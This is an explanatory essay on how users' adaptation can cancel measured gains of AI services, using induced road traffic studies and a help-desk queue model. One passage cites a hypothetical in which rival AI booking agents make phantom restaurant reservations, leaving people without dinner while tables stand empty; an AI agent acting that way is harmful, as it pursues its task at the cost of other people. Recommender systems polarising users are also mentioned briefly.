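# How users' adaptation can cancel the measured gains of an AI service, and what induced traffic teaches about it

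## What it means for adaptation to erase a benefit

When a service improves, people change how they use it, and those changes can cancel some or all of the improvement. Roads are the best-measured example. British transport officials recognised from the 1930s that new roads bring new traffic. The same thing can happen to an artificial intelligence (AI) service. A company might build a system that shortens a queue or speeds up a task at launch, then find a year later that waiting or task times have risen back towards their original level.

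In 2014 the Highways Agency, the government body that then ran England's motorways, widened part of the M25, the motorway that rings London. It turned the hard shoulder into a fourth lane along 16 miles north of the city, between junctions 23 and 27, and added variable speed limits. At first drivers saved time. *SM-ALR Monitoring* (2016), by Highways England, the government company that replaced the agency in 2015, shows that average journey times fell 5% clockwise and 9% anticlockwise, although the road already carried 10% more traffic. A year later the saving had almost disappeared. Highways England's *M25 J23-27 Second Year Evaluation Report* (2017) shows that the clockwise trip took 3% longer than before the widening, and the anticlockwise trip 0.5% less. By the third year traffic had grown 16%, compared with about 7% on the region's motorways. Highways England's *Smart Motorway All Lane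 Running M25 J23-27 Monitoring Third Year Report* (2018) gives a clockwise trip three seconds longer than the original 15 minutes 47 seconds, and an anticlockwise one 15 seconds shorter.

Metz (2019), in *Time savings were key to the M25 smart motorway project*, treats this as a clear case of induced traffic, meaning extra vehicle travel that a road improvement causes. He argues that people allow themselves a roughly constant amount of time for travel, so they use a faster road to reach places farther away. Optional trips would change first, which fits the rise of up to 23% in weekend traffic. Traffic growth is probably a large part of the explanation, but not all of it. The first-year figures cover only six months, and Highways England did not consider them comparable with the later twelve-month samples. A congested roundabout at junction 25 also caused much of the clockwise delay, and the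 variable speed limits slow drivers on purpose at busy times.

Suppose a clinic installs an AI system that answers routine phone calls, and the average wait drops. Patients who used to put up with minor complaints start calling, and others stop checking the clinic's website first. These extra calls may lengthen the wait again, cancelling some or all of the improvement.

### The offset share

Four terms make that question precise. The *target metric* is the number that an AI system's makers build it to improve, or that others judge it by: average wait, say, or time per task. The *fixed-behaviour effect* is the change in that number if everyone went on using the service exactly as before. The *equilibrium effect* is the change once people have finished adjusting to the improved service. The *offset share* is the part of the fixed-behaviour gain that adaptation removes:

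offset share = 1 − (equilibrium gain / fixed-behaviour gain)

If the clinic's system would cut the wait by ten minutes with callers' habits unchanged, but the wait falls by only four, the offset share is 0.6. The share is 0 if the whole gain remains, 1 if none does, and above 1 if callers wait longer than they would have without the system. It can also be negative, because some adaptation adds to the gain. In *Impact of Induced Demand on Benefits*, a review for Britain's Department for Transport, Goodwin (2026) notes that responses to better public transport can strengthen the intended benefit. For instance, extra passengers may justify more buses, which shorten the wait.

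The hard part of using the formula is measuring its inputs. Using the M25's first-year saving as the fixed-behaviour gain and its third-year saving as the equilibrium gain gives an offset share of about 0.84 anticlockwise and 1.08 clockwise. Neither figure is very reliable. Drivers had already begun to adapt by the time of the first-year measurements, so the true fixed-behaviour gain was probably larger than 5% or 9%. The third-year journey times also include delay from traffic that would have come even without a fourth lane, which makes the surviving gain look too small.

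The right comparison is with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the change. National Highways' *M25 junctions 23 to 27 all lane running five-year post-opening project evaluation* found that journey times in 2019 were similar to or longer than those in 2012, but shorter than the estimate for 2019 had the road kept three lanes. The remaining benefit was only 64 vehicle hours in the fifth year. More than 70,000 vehicles used the road in each direction on an average weekday, so even if all 64 hours were saved on a single such day, the saving would be less than two seconds per vehicle.

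AI developers tend to measure something close to the fixed-behaviour effect. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that this is built into the field's methods. A developer trains a model on past data, scores it on a test set that does not react, and then releases it among people who do. Their formal version starts from *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the probability that the world moves to state *s*′ when the system takes action *a* in state *s*. The standard set-up holds *P* fixed. Once people respond to a deployed system's policy π (its rule for choosing actions), the probabilities become *P*<sub>π</sub>, which depend on that policy. A system tuned to the old probabilities then does worse, or at least differently, under the new ones.

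Trivedi and colleagues go further and claim that more capable systems will undermine themselves faster, because a system that exploits a pattern harder gives everyone else more reason to break it. They argue for this but don't measure it, and the bus example shows that responses can also help. Their description of equilibrium as a moving target is better supported. Traffic on the M25 was higher after five years than after three, so "finished adjusting" is an idealisation even for a road.

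### Four ways people adapt

Users' simplest response is to use the service more. The M25's weekend drivers did this, and so does an office worker who asks an AI model for five drafts when one used to be enough. Extra use harms other users only if the service is congestible, meaning that it gets worse for each user as more people use it, as a motorway does at rush hour. A chatbot with spare servers is much less congestible, but the office worker still spends time reading five drafts instead of one.

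People may instead put in less care or effort. For example, a radiologist who expects the software to flag tumours may look less closely at each scan. This doesn't depend on many people adapting, so a single user can lose the whole gain. People can also gradually lose skills they no longer practise. Trivedi and colleagues mention pilots who rely heavily on autopilot and fly less well by hand.

A third response is to compete with others who have the same tool. An AI-polished cover letter stops making a job applicant stand out once every applicant has one. Trivedi and colleagues invent a darker example, set in San Francisco in 2027, in which rival AI booking agents make phantom reservations and restaurants overbook to compensate. Each agent does its own job perfectly, but hundreds of people fail to get dinner while tables stand empty.

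Finally, people change their behaviour to influence the system, as when applicants fill their résumés with the words they think a screening program rewards. The damage comes through the system's input, because the program's use has made applicants differ from the ones in its training data.

Real cases mix these four. A phantom reservation is both a move in a competition and an attempt to steer the restaurant's software. It still helps to distinguish the four because their remedies differ. Adding servers, for example, would not help the radiologist.

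### Three things that look similar

A metric can rise and then fall because of a *novelty effect*. People try a new feature out of curiosity, and use returns to normal once the curiosity wears off. The early figure was inflated, so there was less of a gain to erase. One way to distinguish this from adaptation is to watch people who arrive late. Newcomers to a novel feature get a burst of curiosity whenever they join, whereas drivers who first tried the M25 in its third year found the road already full.

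*Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In the version relevant here, the metric was a poor proxy from the start. A video service that maximises minutes watched may raise that number and keep it high while viewers grow no happier. When adaptation erases a gain, the metric itself comes back down. Trivedi and colleagues group recommender systems that raise engagement and polarise their users with their other examples, but if engagement stays high, that is a proxy problem by the definitions used here. The distinction is less clear where people steer a system. When applicants write résumés to suit the software that scores them, the scores become less informative, and many people would call that Goodhart's law as well.

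*Induced demand* is only the extra use that exists because the service improved, so it excludes growth that would have happened anyway. National Highways counted 22% more weekday traffic on the widened M25 in 2019 than in 2012, but judged from regional and national trends that traffic might have grown 12–17% without the scheme. The fourth lane could explain the remaining 5 to 10 percentage points, but some of those vehicles had only switched from other roads.

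Mistakes here can make a project look better than it is, as well as worse. National Highways also argued that three lanes could not have carried the traffic of 2019 without slowing down. That is surely right, but some of that traffic was there because of the fourth lane. Goodwin warns more generally that planners who ignore induced traffic make conditions look too bad without the project and too good with it.

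AI use poses the same problem in a more extreme form. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports how many tokens (the small chunks of text that language models process) passed through one platform serving models from many developers. The total rose from about 45 trillion in the first half of 2025 to about 601 trillion in the first half of 2026. Some of that growth must be a response to better models, and some came from firms that were going to adopt AI anyway, but we can't tell from the totals how much came from each.

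### Rebound and the Jevons paradox

Energy economists have studied partial offsets for decades and call them *rebound*. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, explain that efficiency improvements tend to save less energy than expected because energy use rises again. Their stock example is a driver who buys a more efficient car and then drives more. Economists usually express rebound as a percentage of the expected saving, so a rebound of 20% is an offset share of 0.2.

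The *Jevons paradox* occurs when a gain in efficiency leaves total use of the resource higher than before. It is named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in *The Coal Question* (1865) that better steam engines would make Britain burn more coal. He called the opposite expectation "wholly a confusion of ideas" and thought that new ways of saving fuel raised consumption "as a rule" (reproduced in *Quotes, data and comments*). This has not held up well as a general rule. Energy economists call the same outcome backfire, and Gillingham and colleagues found little support for it in existing research, though they were less certain about effects that come through innovation and productivity growth.

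Elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity for a 1% change in another, separates a rebound from the paradox. Suppose an engine needs 1% less coal for the same work, and the price of that work falls by 1%. If customers then buy 0.3% more work, coal use falls by about 0.7%, and the rebound is 30%. If they buy 1% more, coal use stays about the same. If they buy more than that, coal use rises, which is the paradox.

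Writers on AI often don't distinguish the rebound effect from the Jevons paradox. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) applies Jevons's name to effects that "partly or fully offset" an energy saving, and *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) uses "rebound effect" and "Jevons' paradox" interchangeably. The difference matters because a 30% rebound leaves most of the saving intact.

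*Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), which concerns AI systems that check a firm's work, more cautiously treats the paradox as a hypothesis to test. A firm that used to check 10% of its transactions might check all of them once checks become cheap. With ten times as many checks, total spending rises if the price per check drops by less than 90%, and falls if it drops by more. Any rebound might also be limited to routine checks, while good judgement on difficult, high-stakes cases stays scarce.

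The paradox also concerns a total, such as coal burned or electricity used, while waiting time and time per task are averages per person. The total can rise while the averages fall. If each AI query needs a tenth of the electricity and people make twenty times as many queries, electricity use doubles, yet every user may still get quick, cheap answers. We therefore can't infer the offset share for waiting time from an offset share above 1 for electricity.

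### An erased gain and the people who use the service

The M25's drivers still got some benefit, since the road carries more people in about the same time per trip. Highways England presented the result in those terms. Metz objected that the economic case for the scheme had rested on faster journeys, with time savings worth £475 million to business users. But he also wants planners to put a value on the farther destinations that people can now reach. The same disagreement appears in AI policy. *Position* (2026) defends a tax on AI tokens. It describes the opposing view, that cheaper AI induces more use and so spreads gains in productivity and welfare, but argues that unemployment and inequality matter more.

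Goodwin accepts that people who make the extra trips benefit from them, since otherwise they would stay at home. Their trips also delay everyone else, and on a congested road the harm from the delay can exceed the benefit of the new trips. So the metric alone doesn't show whether users are better off. Finding out requires an estimate of how much they would pay for the service beyond the money and time they spend on it.

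Whether adaptation erases a benefit also depends on how people adapt. A radiologist who relies on the AI and looks less closely at scans has easier work, but the patient bears the risk of a missed finding. If all applicants buy the same letter-writing tool, they may be ranked as they were before, and each will have paid for a subscription.

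## What studies of road building found

The M25 shows that a widened road can fill up again, but one motorway isn't enough to establish how much of the benefit is usually lost. Researchers have tried to work this out by comparing many roads or cities over years or decades. Their estimates range from very little extra traffic to more than enough to fill the new lanes. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they measure and how long after construction they measure it.

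### An old observation and an official reversal

*Induced Travel Estimation Revisited* (Manville, 2024) quotes a Los Angeles transportation official who complained in 1928 that newly opened or widened streets filled at once with cars that used to stay in their garages. Ten years later, Charles Bressey and Edwin Lutyens made the same point to Britain's Ministry of Transport about London's Great West Road. As Goodwin recounts, the road opened in 1925 and immediately carried about four and a half times the old route's traffic. Traffic on the old route did not fall, and both roads grew steadily busier. Bressey and Lutyens took this as proof that "new roads create new traffic". Rising car ownership would have caused some of the later growth anyway, but it can't explain a jump on opening.

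The ministry accepted this, and in 1968 it reported that large schemes had often drawn 5% to 25% more traffic than the normal forecast. But in the late 1970s it decided that new capacity did not materially affect traffic, except in a few special cases such as estuary crossings. Throughout the 1980s its appraisals of major roads normally assumed no induced traffic. Goodwin knows of no published evidence for the change. He reports two suggested motives, to simplify modelling and to make a more persuasive case for roads that officials thought essential.

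The Standing Advisory Committee on Trunk Road Assessment (SACTRA), which advised the government on road appraisal and included Goodwin, rejected that assumption in 1994. The committee compared traffic counts from new roads with demand studies, surveys and model tests, and returned to roughly the 1968 position. The department accepted most of its recommendations, but one dispute remained unresolved. Officials had said that induced traffic, if it existed, would make their forecasts too low. The forecasts were too low, but officials blamed a separate underestimate of national traffic growth. SACTRA doubted their correction for that underestimate but lacked the data to settle the matter.

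An extra 5% to 25% of traffic may still leave a widened road faster than it was. The American economist Anthony Downs made a stronger claim in 1962, which became known as the *fundamental law of highway congestion*. Hymel, Small and Van Dender (2010), in *Induced Demand and Rebound Effects in Road Transport*, count him among several writers who thought that new traffic would cancel almost all the relief from new capacity. Another was the British researcher Reuben Smeed, who wrote in 1968 that traffic in British cities adjusts to a "barely tolerable speed". Smeed reckoned that central London might have four or five times as much traffic if congestion didn't put people off. If congestion holds back that many trips, some of them would soon fill a new lane.

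### Testing the law on 228 American cities

Downs's law amounts to an elasticity of 1 between highway capacity and traffic. Let *R* be a city's lane-kilometres of highway (a kilometre of four-lane road counts as four), *Q* the total distance that vehicles drive on them, and *ρ* the elasticity of *Q* with respect to *R*. When *R* grows by 1%, traffic per lane falls by about (1 − *ρ*)%, whereas it would fall by about 1% if drivers didn't change their behaviour. The offset share for a modest expansion is therefore roughly *ρ*.

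This shortcut uses traffic per lane as a stand-in for speed and ignores the time of day. Some drivers who used to leave early to avoid rush hour will return to driving at rush hour once the road improves. They add nothing to *Q*, but they slow rush-hour traffic, so the offset at that time can be larger than *ρ*.

Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, estimated *ρ* for interstate highways in 228 US metropolitan areas, using official traffic data for 1983, 1993 and 2003. Their basic equation is

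ln *Q* = *a* + *ρ* ln *R* + *bX* + *ε*

where *X* stands for a city's known features, such as population and climate, and *ε* for everything else that affects driving. The difficulty is that traffic also causes roads. If planners build where they expect driving to grow, *ρ* will look too large. If they build to prop up declining cities, it will look too small. Duranton and Turner therefore estimated it in three ways.

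The simplest method compared cities with each other, allowing for population and geography, and gave an estimate of 0.86. The second compared each city with itself ten years earlier, which removes the effect of anything permanently different about a city such as Houston, and gave 1.00. But it doesn't rule out a local boom bringing both new roads and new traffic in the same decade.

For the third method they needed *instruments*. An instrument, in this case, is something that affects how many highways a city has today but has no other connection with how much people there now drive. They used three:

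- **The 1947 plan for the interstate network.** Its designers set out to link the main cities and serve national defence. The planned mileage in a city followed its population but had no relation to how fast it was growing at the time.
- **The main railways of 1898.** Private companies laid these out to make money in a much smaller and more agricultural economy. Many of the lines later became roads.
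- **The routes of exploring expeditions between 1835 and 1850.** One was an 1849 search for a commercial route between San Antonio and El Paso. Explorers looked for easy ground, and many interstates follow the same routes.

If a city has more interstate because an expedition once crossed the site, its traffic in 1993 is unlikely to have caused the extra lanes. Large cities tend to have both more planned highway and more driving, so the argument works only after controlling for population and geography. The elasticity was 1.03 when all three instruments were used together. Duranton and Turner consider this their most defensible figure and a confirmation of Downs's law.

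The best reason to believe the result is that the methods agree. Each has a different weakness, so it would be a coincidence if they were all wrong by the same amount. The estimate of 1.03 is less precise than that agreement might suggest, with a standard error of 0.11 and a 95% range of roughly 0.8 to 1.25. The 1947 plan alone gives 1.10, and the exploration routes alone give 0.75. The data are therefore compatible with a fifth of the congestion relief lasting, and also with congestion getting somewhat worse.

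Duranton and Turner also tested two predictions of the law. The first is that better public transport shouldn't reduce traffic, because new drivers will replace those who leave the road. They found no evidence that bus services reduced traffic. The second is that each city has a natural level of traffic per lane and drifts back towards it. Cities with unusually empty interstates did see faster traffic growth in the following decade.

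The study measured distance driven, not speed, and inferred from it that congestion would not improve. Its result is also strongest for interstates, which carry only about 24% of traffic in built-up areas, while other major urban roads carry 62%. For those other roads, the study found elasticities of 0.67 to 0.89, but only by the simple comparison between cities, because the historical instruments don't predict where such roads are.

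New roads explain only a small part of the growth in traffic, even with an elasticity near one. Between 1983 and 2003, the average metropolitan area gained about 12% more interstate lane-kilometres, while driving on its interstates roughly doubled. On Duranton and Turner's estimate, the new lanes would explain a rise of only about 13%. The rest came from other causes, such as population growth.

### Where the new traffic came from

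Duranton and Turner then examined the sources of the extra traffic. They estimated that a 10% expansion of a city's interstates would increase interstate traffic by 10.3%, and calculated how much of that increase each source could account for.

| Source of the new interstate traffic | Share of the increase | Why the range is wide |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks and other commercial driving | 19–29% | Estimates of how strongly trucking responds differ |
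| More driving by households | 9–39% | The extra driving may be all on interstates or spread over every road |
| People moving to the city | 5–21% | Estimates of how much traffic population growth adds differ |
| Diversion from other roads | 0–10% | Other major roads may lose a little traffic or none |

These ranges add up to between 33% and 99% of the increase. The four sources therefore explain all of it only if each is close to its maximum, so the accounting is more a plausibility check than a measurement.

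Still, the small figure for diversion is informative, because a natural objection to the idea of induced traffic is that cars on a new road have merely left an old one. The figure also fits what Bressey and Lutyens saw on the Great West Road. The figure for trucks is striking too, since trucks made up only 13% of interstate traffic. British appraisers still generally assume that new roads induce no freight traffic, which Goodwin calls untenable. The American evidence supports him, though estimates of trucking's response vary widely, from slightly more than proportional to more than double that.

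Some of this traffic must have come from other places. A family that moves to a city with good roads no longer drives in its old city, and a long-distance truck may have switched from a highway in another region. The city that built the road is just as congested either way, but total driving in the country grows by less than the increase measured in that city.

### Japan, Europe and the effect of tolls

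Garcia-López, Pasidis and Viladecans-Marsal (2021), in *Congestion in highways when tolls and railroads matter*, repeated the exercise for 545 European cities in 1985, 1995 and 2005. They used an even older instrument, the Roman road network. Because Roman roads don't change from decade to decade, they multiplied each city's Roman mileage by the share of the country's modern highway network that was complete in each year. Their preferred elasticity is 1.2, and they cite a similar estimate of 1.24 from Hsu and Zhang's 2014 study of 189 urban areas in Japan.

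The European estimate is much less precise than the American one, with a 95% range of roughly 0.6 to 1.8. Garcia-López and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence doesn't make clear whether the law holds in full. They consider a version that also accounts for railways more reliable. That version gives elasticities of 1.4 to 2.2, but the historical routes predict the modern networks far less well in it, so it only weakly supports a stronger claim.

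The same railway estimates are also hard to reconcile with the law. They suggest that 1% more railway reduces highway traffic by about 0.5%, but by Duranton and Turner's reasoning, other drivers should replace those who switch to the train. Garcia-López and colleagues point out that the American study looked mainly at buses, which get stuck in the same traffic as cars. That may explain why buses attract few drivers, but not why nobody replaces the drivers who switch to trains.

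Garcia-López and colleagues also examined tolls, which can deter trips that congestion would otherwise have deterred. Almost half of the cities had some tolled highways, and 77 had tolls on all their highways. They put the elasticity of traffic with respect to road space at 1.9 in cities without tolls and only 0.3 where every highway has them. By their estimates, traffic grows at least in proportion to road space as long as tolls cover less than about 56% of the network.

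These numbers are rough, but the direction of the difference seems fairly reliable. The data on tolls come from 2005 alone, and governments may have put tolls on the busiest roads. That is less likely because most of the tolls were meant to pay for construction and upkeep, and dropping the 14 cities that have adopted congestion charges doesn't change the result.

### Lower estimates and what they measure

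Hymel and colleagues obtained far smaller figures. They related all driving in each US state between 1966 and 2004 to the length of its roads, and found an elasticity of 0.037 within a year and 0.186 in the long run, under 2004 conditions. It would be a misreading to treat these figures as offset shares and conclude that most of the benefit of new roads survives. They say that their results don't necessarily conflict with dramatic increases in traffic on particular roads.

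The studies differ mainly in the size of the area they cover. Traffic that a widened highway draws from a nearby town appears as an increase in a study of the highway, but not in a study of the whole state. A state also contains long stretches of road that were never congested. Extra space there relieves no delay, so it attracts traffic only by making new places easier to reach. A statewide average hides the effect on crowded urban roads, where congestion relief matters.

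The results also depend on the type of road studied. Duranton and Turner compared interstate lanes with interstate traffic. Since interstates carry about a quarter of urban driving, 10% more traffic on them adds only about 2.4% to driving on all roads. Traffic can therefore fully offset new capacity on one type of road while adding little to total driving. This doesn't explain the difference between the two studies' results, however, because Hymel and colleagues considered an expansion of every kind of road.

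The state-level estimates also have weaknesses. Hymel and colleagues model how driving, congestion and car ownership affect each other, but they treat road building as given, so they don't correct for roads built in response to traffic. Estimates of this kind can also change a lot with small changes to the model or data. Hymel and colleagues reran an earlier state-level model by Robert Noland and changed it step by step. Adjusting incomes with a different price index cut the short-run elasticity from 0.138 to 0.086. Adding more years of data and more control variables lowered it to 0.012.

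Before Duranton and Turner, the American planning scholar Robert Cervero tried to account for traffic also leading to road building. He and Mark Hansen studied 34 urban counties in California over 22 years and modelled road building and driving as causes of each other. According to Hymel and colleagues, the two still found elasticities of 0.6 in the short run and 0.8 in the long run. Cervero's later study of 24 Californian freeway projects, which modelled congestion and property development explicitly, found elasticities of only 0.10 in the short run and 0.39 in the long run.

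Duranton and Turner object to the instruments in the county study. Cervero and Hansen used about 20, including features of the local geography, but a mild climate, for example, may encourage driving directly as well as influence where roads are built. Duranton and Turner did find a hint of Cervero's effect in their own data. Cities that added more lanes after 1993 had already seen slightly faster traffic growth in the decade before. This could mean that road builders respond to traffic, or just that cities that build roads in one decade tend to build in the next. However, Duranton and Turner's own instruments raised the estimate overall. If planners had mainly been responding to traffic, correcting for that should have lowered it.

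| Study | Roads and area | Elasticity of driving |
|---|---|---|
| Duranton and Turner | Interstates, US metropolitan areas | 1.03 |
| Duranton and Turner | Other major urban roads, US | 0.67–0.89, without instruments |
| Hsu and Zhang | Expressways, Japanese urban areas | 1.24 |
| Garcia-López and colleagues | Highways, European cities | 1.2 overall; 1.9 without tolls, 0.3 with tolls throughout |
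| Cervero and Hansen | Urban counties, California | 0.6 short run, 0.8 long run |
| Cervero | 24 freeway projects, California | 0.10 short run, 0.39 long run |
| Hymel and colleagues | All roads, US states | 0.037 short run, 0.186 long run |

### The argument over California's calculator

In California, these differences now affect how much it costs to widen a road. The state treats additional driving as an environmental harm, and agencies widening a road must offset the driving that the expansion will induce. One of the state's preferred tools is a calculator from the National Center for Sustainable Transportation, a university research group, which applies an elasticity of 1 to freeway expansions. For 20 new lane-miles in the Riverside–San Bernardino area, it predicts about 100 million extra vehicle-miles a year.

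In 2023 a regional planning agency in southern California asked eight experts whether that elasticity applied to toll lanes that carpools can use free or at a discount. Manville ran the panel, and Duranton sat on it. The members hardly discussed toll lanes, because they couldn't agree about ordinary lanes. The academics mostly accepted an elasticity of 1, but the practitioners mostly doubted it, and one wrote that the figure was incorrect and that planners should not apply it generally. The practitioners thought it took too little account of local conditions, and they pointed to the lower estimates in older studies.

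Manville agrees with the academics about ordinary lanes. Some projects will induce more traffic than the average and some less, but he thinks planners should use the average unless they have a specific reason to think a project differs. Some of the objections are confused. For instance, total driving has fallen in many places, but that doesn't show how strongly drivers would respond to a new lane. He also sets aside the older studies because they didn't properly account for roads being built in response to traffic, or looked only at the expanded road. The usual alternative, a computer model of regional travel, tends to underestimate induced traffic because it handles feedback poorly.

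His criticism of studies that look only at the expanded road is right, but the error can go either way. Such a study misses new traffic on the streets that lead to the freeway. It also counts cars that switched from a parallel road as new traffic, which is why Hymel and colleagues suspect that Cervero's figures are too high for a whole region. So we can't tell whether a correction would raise or lower them.

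The practitioners have a stronger case about individual projects than about the average. On the M25, National Highways' figures imply that a third more lanes brought only 4% to 9% more traffic. That is an elasticity of perhaps 0.1 to 0.3 on that stretch, excluding any new traffic on surrounding roads. Much of the lost time saving had other causes, so a calculator with an elasticity of 1 might have given roughly the right journey times while greatly overestimating the new traffic.

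Manville names two reasons why the average might change. Agencies now widen existing roads more often than they build new ones, and people who can do more online may respond less to new road space. Neither has been properly tested. The European data give some evidence on widening, because Garcia-López and colleagues estimated the effects of longer highways and additional lanes separately. Both increased traffic, but additional lanes had the larger effect. However, their figures imply that adding one lane throughout would roughly triple traffic, which is hard to believe.

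Manville had no direct evidence on toll lanes and argued from theory. Drivers who pay to use a new lane leave space on the free lanes beside it, and that space attracts new trips as space on any free lane would. He concludes that an elasticity of 1 is probably right for the region as a whole. This may be consistent with the low figure for fully tolled European cities, because a driver who changes highway there frees up no unpriced highway space.

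### How long the traffic takes to arrive

Drivers can try a new route the day it opens, but changing jobs, moving house, or building a warehouse or a suburb takes years. According to Goodwin, SACTRA concluded that induced traffic may double between the first and fifth years after a road opens. The department reflected this in its 1994 guidance, which told planners to test the opening year with one set of elasticities and later years with values up to twice as high.

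Hymel and colleagues' model implies a slower build-up. They estimate that drivers complete about 21% of the remaining adjustment each year. After *n* years, drivers have made 1 − 0.79<sup>*n*</sup> of the full response, which is about two-thirds after five years and nine-tenths after ten. Hymel and colleagues note that errors in the driving data that persist from year to year could make the adjustment look slower than it is.

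Duranton and Turner's results are consistent with most of the adaptation happening within a decade. Lanes that cities added between 1983 and 1993 had no detectable further effect on traffic growth between 1993 and 2003. The M25 lost most of its time saving by its second year. An evaluation after one year can therefore capture anything from a small part of the adaptation to nearly all of it, and we can't tell which from the elasticities alone.

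Traffic also seems to fall when cities lose road space. Goodwin and two colleagues collected about 100 cases in which cities had taken road space away, usually for buses or pedestrians, or had lost it through accidents. Traffic tended to fall, and congestion was often less severe than people had feared. In the American data, interstate traffic also fell where lane-kilometres decreased, with an elasticity of about 0.8, although many of those reductions were probably temporary closures.

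### How much of the gain survives, and where

It is reasonable to expect full offset on toll-free highways in large, congested urban areas over about ten years, meaning that somewhere between 80% and slightly more than 100% of the congestion relief is lost. The best American estimate is close to 1, three different methods roughly agree on it, and the Japanese and European figures are at least as high. Full offset is an average for metropolitan areas, and individual roads can differ widely from it.

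For other major urban roads, the evidence suggests a partial offset of perhaps two-thirds to nine-tenths. This is much less certain than the interstate result, because nobody has been able to correct for these roads being built in response to traffic. That correction raised the interstate figure from 0.86 to 1.03. On uncongested rural roads, new traffic still comes, but it erases little gain because there was little delay to relieve.

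The evidence for no offset is weak. Hymel and colleagues mention one study, by Mokhtarian and others in 2002, that found essentially no induced travel, but it counted trips rather than miles, so it would miss the extra driving when someone uses a faster road to reach a shop twice as far away. The best evidence that most of a gain can remain comes from European cities with tolls on every highway, where the estimated offset is about 30%.

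## Models of when gains survive, shrink or reverse

Tolls on European highways seem to make a large difference to how much of the benefit of new lanes lasts. A simple economic model explains why, and it applies to any service that slows down as more people use it. Other models show how a gain can turn into a loss, in some cases without any extra users.

### Where use settles

Duranton and Turner start their road study from this model. As before, *Q* is the amount of driving in a city and *R* its road space. *P*(*Q*) is what people would give up, in time and money, for the least valuable kilometre they drive. It falls as *Q* rises, because people make their most important trips first. If *C*(*R*, *Q*) is the total cost of all that driving, traffic settles where

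*P*(*Q*) = *C*(*R*, *Q*) / *Q*

The right-hand side is the average cost of a kilometre, which rises with traffic because of congestion. If it were below *P*(*Q*), more people would drive, and if it were above, some would stay at home. New lanes lower the average cost at every level of traffic, so driving increases until the two sides are equal again. The average cost ends up lower than before, but not as low as it would have been if traffic had not grown.

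How much delay the new lanes remove depends on how many more people would drive if delay fell slightly. If a great many would, they fill the new lanes and almost none of the gain remains. An elasticity near 1, like the estimate for American interstates, suggests this kind of demand.

An AI-run help desk can work the same way. Suppose the average wait in minutes is

wait = 20*Q* / *K*

where *Q* is the number of queries per hour and *K* measures the desk's capacity. At first both are 100, so customers wait 20 minutes. The company then installs an optimizer that raises *K* to 125. If the same 100 queries keep coming, the wait falls to 16 minutes, a fixed-behaviour gain of four. But some customers didn't bother to ask when the wait was 20 minutes. Let *s* be the number of extra queries per hour that each minute off the wait attracts:

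*Q* = 100 + *s*(20 − wait)

Solving the two equations together gives the point where use settles.

| Extra queries per minute saved (*s*) | Queries per hour | Wait (minutes) | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 16.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 111.1 | 17.8 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 119.0 | 19.0 | 0.76 |
| Without limit | nears 125 | nears 20 | nears 1 |

The offset share here is *ms*/(1 + *ms*), where *m* is the number of minutes that one more query per hour adds to everyone's wait. With the optimizer in place, *m* is 20/125, or 0.16. Although *m* is constant in the formula, in a real queue it rises as the queue nears full capacity. The offset therefore tends to be larger at very busy desks, which are also the most likely to buy an optimizer.

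The measured loss also depends on when the evaluator measures it. Suppose *s* is 5 and customers respond each day to the previous day's wait. The wait is 16 minutes on the first day, then 19.2, 16.6 and 18.7, and it eventually settles at 17.8. An evaluator who measured only the second day would find that 80% of the gain had been lost, and one who measured only the third would find a loss of 16%. If *s* is 20, the swings grow. The 16-minute wait attracts 180 queries an hour, the wait rises to almost 29 minutes, and the next day nobody calls. The equilibrium of 19 minutes still exists, but customers reach it only if they change their habits more gradually.

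### What makes the offset large

The service has to be congestible, so that *m* is well above zero. A provider can prevent congestion by adding capacity as demand grows. With *s* at 5, a 16-minute wait attracts 120 queries an hour, and the desk could serve them all with that wait if it raised *K* to 150.

A large offset also requires that people pay little or nothing for each use. Waiting then deters some of them, as a price would. At the original desk, a customer who sends one more query per hour waits about 20 minutes, but also adds 0.2 minutes to each of the other 100 waits, or another 20 minutes in total, which the customer has no reason to consider. If the company introduced a charge that customers disliked as much as four minutes of waiting, queries would stay at 100 and the wait at 16 minutes, however large *s* was. An existing charge that stays the same protects the gain less well,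 but it still helps by making the wait a smaller part of what people consider.

Finally, there must be a lot of unmet demand, which makes *s* large. If nearly everyone with a problem already calls, a shorter wait won't attract many more queries. Unmet demand is hard to see in advance because a help desk's records don't include people who decided not to call.

AI services differ a lot in these respects. A help desk that passes difficult cases to human staff may meet all three conditions, since staff time is scarce, calls are usually free, and many people with a problem don't call. Route guidance on toll-free city streets probably meets them too, because the streets get congested even if the software can handle more users. A chatbot with a flat monthly fee charges nothing for an extra question and probably has plenty of unmet demand. But its provider can usually buy more computing power, so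 extra use slows it down mainly at peak times or when chips are short. Firms that pay per token face a price on each use, so they are likely to see a smaller offset in waiting time. These judgements are based on how the services work, not on measurements.

### When an improvement makes everyone slower

In the help-desk model, the offset share can approach 1 but can't exceed it. In other settings it can exceed 1, if the improved service draws people away from an alternative that gets worse as they leave. Transport economists call this the *Downs–Thomson paradox*, after Anthony Downs and J. Michael Thomson.

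Suppose 100 commuters choose between a road and a train. With *D* drivers, the road takes 20 + 0.6*D* minutes. The train takes 40 + 0.2*D* minutes, because the operator runs fewer trains when it loses passengers. The commuters split evenly, and both trips take 50 minutes. The city then widens the road, which cuts the driving time to 20 + 0.45*D*. If the number of drivers stayed at 50, driving would take 42.5 minutes. But some passengers switch to driving, the operator cuts the timetable, and more passengers switch. The switching stops at 80 drivers, when both trips take 56 minutes. Drivers lose 6 minutes instead of saving the expected 7.5, so the offset share is 1.8.

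The result depends on how the operator reacts. The standard version assumes that the operator must cover its costs, the number of travellers is fixed and trains don't get crowded. *The Downs–Thomson Paradox with responsive transit service* shows that the paradox never occurs if the operator maximises profit. One plausible reason is that such an operator would cut fares to keep passengers. Crowding should also weaken the paradox, since each passenger who leaves a full train makes the trip more comfortable for the others.

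Some laboratory evidence suggests that people behave as the theory predicts. In *Public Transit Capacity and Users' Choice*, an operator chose how much public transport to provide, and participants then chose between it and a road. Adding road capacity raised total travel costs. By the same reasoning, removing road capacity should have lowered them, but it did not, so the damage may be harder to undo than the theory implies.

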